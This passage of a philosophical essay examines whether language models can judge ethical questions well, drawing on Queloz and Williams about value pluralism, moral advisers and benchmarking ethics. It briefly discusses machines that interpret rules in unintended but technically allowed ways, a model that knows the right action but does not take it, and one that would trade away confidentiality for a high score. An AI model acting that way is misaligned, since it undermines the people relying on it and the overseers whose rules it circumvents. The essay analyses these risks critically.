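### How anyone could tell whether a model judges well

Queloz cites a 2025 experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's practical advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", a New York Times advice column. This is evidence of what people find convincing, but they may have been responding to patience or a fluent style, which don't make advice right. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites studies suggesting that people trust AI systems more than human advisers, and that these systems can subtly influence their moral judgements. People who take a chatbot's advice could usefully ask Williams's question about how they came to believe it.

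Engineers would normally test a system with a benchmark, a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that nobody can make one for ethics. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas such as the runaway trolley as benchmarks, but philosophers invented these to explore why an act might be permissible, not to supply correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about a system's values than about whether it is ethical, because people then have to say which values they mean and whose they are.

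That is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether the values are good. Their argument also doesn't rule out more modest tests. A doctor who entertains dinner guests with a patient's illness has betrayed the patient, and a model that denies this has failed to grasp the concept of betrayal. Examiners can test clear cases like this without a standard for all of ethics. Testing how a model applies what it has learned is harder. According to *Position* (2026), existing evaluations capture what models appear to value but not whether they can apply normative principles to particular cases.

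A model may also identify the right action and not take it. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and separates understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. It argues that current models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. That may well be true of understanding reasons, since explaining them is largely a matter of using words well. But a hospital that lets a model answer its telephones needs to know whether the model will keep information confidential, and a good essay on confidentiality is only weak evidence that it will.

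Examiners should also check whether a model gives the same verdict when they reword the question. This takes ethical judgement, because only some changes of wording should affect the verdict. Suppose they ask a model about the bus driver twenty times. Something is wrong if it advises the doctor to keep quiet when the daughter is called Anna and to speak when she is called Maria. But if its advice changes when they describe her as the person who gives him his medicines, the model is responding to a relevant detail.

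The same difficulty arises across cultures. Some societies treat illness as the whole family's business. A model that gives the same advice to a doctor there and a doctor in Britain is stable, but it may have learned British customs and applied them everywhere. A model that always defers to local custom would have told the Roman father to go ahead. So measuring stability can't replace judging which differences between societies should affect the verdict.

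### Filling gaps in what people have written

Models learn from text that is incomplete and full of mistakes. When asked in 2024 how models could still come to describe the world accurately, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies don't fit. Queloz argues that this hope fails for much of ethics.

In a systematic field, truths are consistent with one another and also support one another. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone knows only that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. They can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column either, because it must be in one of the other two squares of the middle row. Similarly, a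 model that has never read that Prague is east of Paris can in principle infer it from the fact that Paris is west of Prague.

A systematic field also helps correct errors. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. However well their lies fit together, they will probably contradict something he has established independently, and he can then reconsider everything else they told him. A model could do the same if its trainers marked some sources as reliable.

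The connections between truths can spread errors too. If *P* and *Q* are both true, so is "*P* or not *Q*". A model that wrongly rejects *P* but keeps that statement has to reject *Q* as well, whatever *Q* is about. A careful reasoner would also give up "*P* or not *Q*" if her only reason for believing it had been *P*. Queloz suspects that the models of early 2025 made only limited and indirect use of these connections, because no stage of their training directly rewarded using them. He asks how much the connections could help in principle.

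He thinks the answer may be much less in ethics, because ethics may be an asystematic domain, a field whose truths need not form a single consistent whole connected by inference. He relies on value pluralists, including Williams and Isaiah Berlin, who hold that there are several distinct values, that some unavoidably conflict, and that no common measure or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. The doctor cares about truthfulness and kindness, and she could know everything about one without knowing how much the other matters.

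In a 1978 essay that Queloz quotes, Williams and David Wiggins gave a reason to expect no hidden order in ethics. Chemists look for a few principles behind a great variety of substances because there is a microscopic level for those principles to describe. Ethics has no such level, they argued: "This is not a subject after all where very much is hidden." Queloz adds that our values came from many different traditions, which history mixed together. Anyone who claims that these values already form a neat system should explain how that happened.

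He concludes that a model can't rely on other truths to complete or correct what it has learned about values. If one fact is missing from a list of facts about the grid, it can be worked out from the others. But if everything written about allocating kidneys mentioned only the years of life that patients gain, nobody could deduce that time spent waiting matters too.

Trying to make a model's ethical beliefs consistent could make them worse. When two factual beliefs conflict, at least one is false, but two conflicting ethical beliefs may both be right. For example, a doctor may be right that she ought to reassure a frightened woman and also right that she ought to keep a secret, even if she can't do both. Whichever she chooses, she still has reason to regret not doing the other or to make amends for it. Queloz criticises researchers who took ethical requirements from a model and then filtered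 them for consistency, because the filter may remove something true. Averaging has a similar problem, because the average of people's views on waiting time may be a figure that none of them believes in.

### Does it matter that ethics has no system?

This is partly convincing, but conflicting truths need not contradict each other. "The doctor has a reason to tell the daughter" and "the doctor has a reason not to tell her" can both appear in a consistent description of the case. But the description includes no truth from which anyone could work out which reason is stronger. Queloz's argument doesn't need contradictory truths, because a model that can't derive one ethical truth from others has already lost most of the help that systematicity offered.

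Thick concepts still connect many ethical truths to one another and to facts. For example, if the father gave permission, telling his daughter was not a betrayal, and a model could infer that without having read about such a case. Queloz claims only that ethics is asystematic to some extent. How much this hinders a model depends on how much of ethics consists of unconnected values rather than connections like this one.

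People learn ethics under the same handicap. They can judge cases they have never seen, as McDowell stressed, and they do so without deducing the missing truths from a system. So the lack of a system doesn't prove that a machine will fail, and Queloz admits that models may find other ways of going beyond their training data. Still, his argument does show that success in geography or mathematics is poor evidence of success in ethics. A model can find a mistake in a proof by checking each step, but it has no comparable way to discover that its teachers undervalued the people at the back of the queue.

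A utilitarian will reject the whole argument, since she thinks ethics does have a system, and a very simple one. But she can't expect a model to learn that system from what people have written. Most people write as if promises and loyalty mattered in themselves, so a model that learns faithfully from their text will learn that. She would have to tell the model that most people are mistaken, and it would then be working from her general test.

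### A machine that lists what might matter

Some researchers have tried to represent conflicts of value instead of removing them. A group that included some of Delphi's makers selected 31,000 of the 1.3 million situations that visitors had typed into Delphi's public website. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties relevant to those situations, then trained a model called Kaleido on the result. Given a situation, Kaleido produces a hundred considerations, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and estimates how relevant each of the rest is and whether it supports or opposes the act. For a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's well-being, and explain how each applies.

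This seems a good use for a machine on Williams's view, since he wanted people to keep as many ethical ideas as they can. A doctor too tired to think of the third or fourth consideration could use a reminder. She should be cautious about the relevance scores, though, because Kaleido learned from text that GPT-4 generated. A high score means roughly that GPT-4 would have been likely to mention that value in that situation, which Queloz distinguishes from how important the value is to the person who has to act.

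### The decision that is left over

According to Queloz, even a perfect model of which considerations a person thinks relevant would leave her something to decide. "What should I do?" can mean "What is the thing to do here?", and a friend or a machine can answer that. But she can also ask it when she has that answer and still has to make up her mind. The doctor may accept that the thing to do is to ring the father, hate the idea, and ask herself whether she is going to do it. Even if she resolves always to follow the machine, she still has to decide whether to ring now or after lunch, and how to begin.

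Queloz thinks this would be true even if ethics were systematic, but that conflicts of value make the person's own part larger. His example is someone choosing between philosophy and consulting. Each career is better in some respects, and more information might not settle the choice. The person can still choose for reasons, by finding out which ones matter more to him. The conclusion expresses something about him, and it would be odd to derive it from a general truth about which career anyone should take.

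The argument works well for a career, but many ethical decisions aren't personal in this way. A patient on the kidney list would be alarmed to learn that the committee had turned him down because of what its chairwoman had discovered about herself. He wants a reason that would be the same whoever chaired the committee. Queloz accepts elsewhere that public decisions need such reasons, so he can accept this point.

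The argument also applies to every adviser, human or artificial. A daughter can't hand her decision over to her mother either, yet asking her mother may be very wise. The argument also has little bearing on machines that act without consulting anyone. If a hospital lets a program allocate its kidneys, no doctor may be left who asks herself what to do about a particular patient. People may have excellent moral and political reasons to keep a doctor involved, such as having someone who can answer for the decision, but those reasons don't follow from the fact that whoever deliberates has to do it for herself.

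### Advisers that know their user

If decisions are partly personal, it seems natural to want an adviser that fits the person. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed one in 2018. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* summarises their idea as a calm, impartial and consistent machine that would still work from the user's own values and help her bring her principles and judgements into reflective equilibrium.

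This would help someone who hasn't noticed that her beliefs conflict, but not the people around the man who cares only about his clan, and it might make him better at defending his values.

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, drew on Queloz's account to argue, surprisingly, that the personal nature of practical deliberation counts against building personalised advisers and in favour of generalist ones. The argument has some merit. A personalised adviser has to learn a woman's values from what she has said and done so far. If deliberation is partly a way of finding out what matters to her now, an adviser that keeps reminding her of her past values could get in the way. A generalist would show her what other people have cared about and let her discover whether she cares about it too.

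In his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops her line of thought but argues that generalist advisers are limited too, for the same reason. If values don't form a system, knowing a great many of them doesn't tell an adviser how to rank them for anybody. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) defends a form of personalisation he calls co-reasoning, in which the machine draws the user into the deliberation and confronts her with discrepancies between the values she states, the values she aspires to and how she behaves. He hopes this will protect her from "value hijacking".

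Lang's adviser resembles the colleague who asks whether the doctor's silence is discretion or cowardice. But a colleague usually has no financial interest in how often the doctor asks for her opinion, and bad advice could damage her own reputation. Queloz raised a political worry of this kind in a later commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). It draws attention to inequalities of power and argues that personalised advisers may turn social injustices into problems of self-improvement. Suppose an exhausted nurse asks her adviser why she keeps losing her temper with patients. It reminds her that she values patience and suggests breathing exercises, but she is losing her temper because the hospital has halved the night staff. The advice may be sincere and fit her values perfectly, but it still protects her employer from a complaint.

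### How consistent should a machine be?

In a companion paper, *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) asks how far the beliefs a machine expresses should form a system. He gives five reasons for wanting some system, which is surprising because he had just argued that ethical truths may not form one. People can hardly treat a machine's statements as beliefs if it asserts one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday with no sign of noticing. Williams said that a person whose beliefs changed like this for internal reasons would have only "propositional moods". Connections between statements also help people understand them, decide whether to accept them, find faults in them and remember them.

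These reasons apply more strongly to some systems than to others. Queloz proposes that we ask which of the five purposes each system has to serve, and for whom. Someone who uses a chatbot for trivia can put up with a few contradictions. A patient who wants to know whether the kidney program treated him fairly needs to see that it applies its principles in the same way to everyone. He also needs the principles to be few enough that the hospital can't produce a new one whenever an old one is inconvenient. Queloz thinks that even for critical purposes, we needn't require a machine to derive its judgements from a handful of axioms.

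The two papers are compatible if we distinguish being consistent about values from applying a decision consistently. The hospital may believe that years of life and years of waiting both matter, with no true exchange rate between them. Once it has settled on 3, though, it should use 3 for everybody. A model that helps the hospital should therefore acknowledge the conflict when people discuss the figure, but ignore it when the program applies the figure. Engineers who trained a model simply to be more consistent would probably get one that ignored the conflict in both cases.

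### Rules that need readers

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that no rule written for a machine can ensure that it behaves as intended. They start from Wittgenstein's claim that a rule can't contain the criteria for its own application. A clever machine, like the pupil who wrote 1004, can interpret its instructions in ways that nobody intended, and these may not be exactly wrong even if nobody would approve of them. The danger is small for a chess program, where an odd way of following the rules only produces a strange game, but it grows with the machine's power to affect the world.

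Their best example comes from American football. Players invented the flying wedge, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the man with the ball and charged. The rules allowed it and it worked extremely well, but it was dangerous and dull, so the authorities banned it. They did this because people valued skill and flair, though neither was in the rules, and perhaps nobody had realised how much they valued them until the wedge threatened them. Adding "play with flair" to the rules wouldn't have helped, because players would have had to interpret that too.

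Badea and Artus want machines to interpret rules in the light of such values. Their proposals include teaching by showing instead of telling, limiting a machine's power to act, and aiming for something like a virtuous character. This is close to Williams's view, and it helps to explain why fixed prohibitions in a company's document always leave some room for interpretation. For example, a model that is banned from helping with weapons still has to decide whether a chemistry student's question is about weapons.

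But teaching by example doesn't avoid the problem, because Wittgenstein's pupil had seen plenty of examples before he went wrong. Most pupils share our sense of what is similar to what, but nobody can guarantee that a machine does. Language models have an advantage over earlier machines because they learn from text that records how people judged countless cases. They will therefore probably judge ordinary situations as we do. We can be much less sure about unusual situations, where people have written little and a powerful machine could do the most damage.

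### Whose understanding, and who may change it

A doctor shares her understanding of confidentiality with her profession and her town, and she can say roughly where it came from. A language model's understanding comes from whoever wrote the text it was trained on, the people who ranked its answers, and the company that told those people what to look for. People who write a lot online influence it more than people who don't, and the raters influence it far more than their number would suggest. Williams allowed that a group who want a theory of their own ethical life may start from beliefs that are merely theirs. A company whose model advises people in a hundred countries can't use that defence, because most of those people had no part in choosing the beliefs.

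The people who share an ethical understanding must also be able to change it. When mothers complained about the hospital's interpreters, the staff changed their practice within the month. A patient can object to a model's understanding of confidentiality, but even if the model agrees with her, its answers to the next patient normally won't change. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) raises this objection to systems whose norms are only implicit in their training. People affected by a decision have no clear point at which to challenge or revise the norm behind it, and such norms also tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. GRACE instead keeps the reasoning about norms in a separate part of the system. A "Moral Advisor" supplies verdicts on particular cases, with reasons, and can revise them later.

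That would make it easier to see what has to change. It would also give the Moral Advisor great authority, so the patient will want to know who holds the position and how she can appeal. In a later commentary, Queloz proposes that the public should be able to challenge the norms an adviser works by. This seems right, and it requires no general test, because the patient can object to a stated norm from her own experience, as the mothers did.

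If every doctor in the country consults the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached it separately. They may feel confident because their colleagues agree, even though those colleagues asked the same source. Williams wanted confidence to have social support but also to survive open argument, and people who all get their arguments from one source may have fewer arguments to consider.

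### Taking part in reflection

Some philosophers deny that a machine of this kind could respond to ethical reasons. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation can't respond to norms, because that requires the capacity to treat some boundaries as categorical and to stop instead of trading them off. The worry is reasonable about a machine that would disclose any patient's secret for a high enough score. But the doctor doesn't treat confidentiality as categorical, since she would warn the daughter if the father's driving put his grandson in danger. She responds to the norm by knowing what it is for and when something else matters more. And the fact that trainers used a score to shape a model doesn't mean that the model trades everything off against a score whenever it answers a question. As Queloz points out, we can infer little about how a model does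 something from what engineers trained it to do.

A more interesting doubt is about what a model has at stake. Williams holds that an outsider can use a community's thick concepts without sharing its concerns. An anthropologist can do this well enough to point out when villagers use one of their own words inconsistently. A language model may be able to do the same, and the villagers would have no reason to ignore a good remark just because a model made it. To that extent, a model can take part in their discussion.

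But people who reflect in Williams's way also have to live by their conclusions. If the doctor decides to keep quiet, she has to meet the daughter in the street. The hospital's staff saw for themselves what was wrong with using sons as interpreters. A model has no friendships to lose if it gives bad advice, and the people who suffer from the advice may never come back to say so. Engineers could feed the results back into the model, which would help, but they would have to decide which results to treat as bad.

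Williams denied that animals could share in deciding how people treat them, because they can't join the argument. Language models can argue about almost anything, but most people think that current ones have no experiences. If that is right, the outcome of the argument can't make the models' lives better or worse. The daughter may get useful help from a model when there is nobody else to ask. But she and her father have to go on living together afterwards, and they may have reason to reopen a question that the model's answer had treated as settled.
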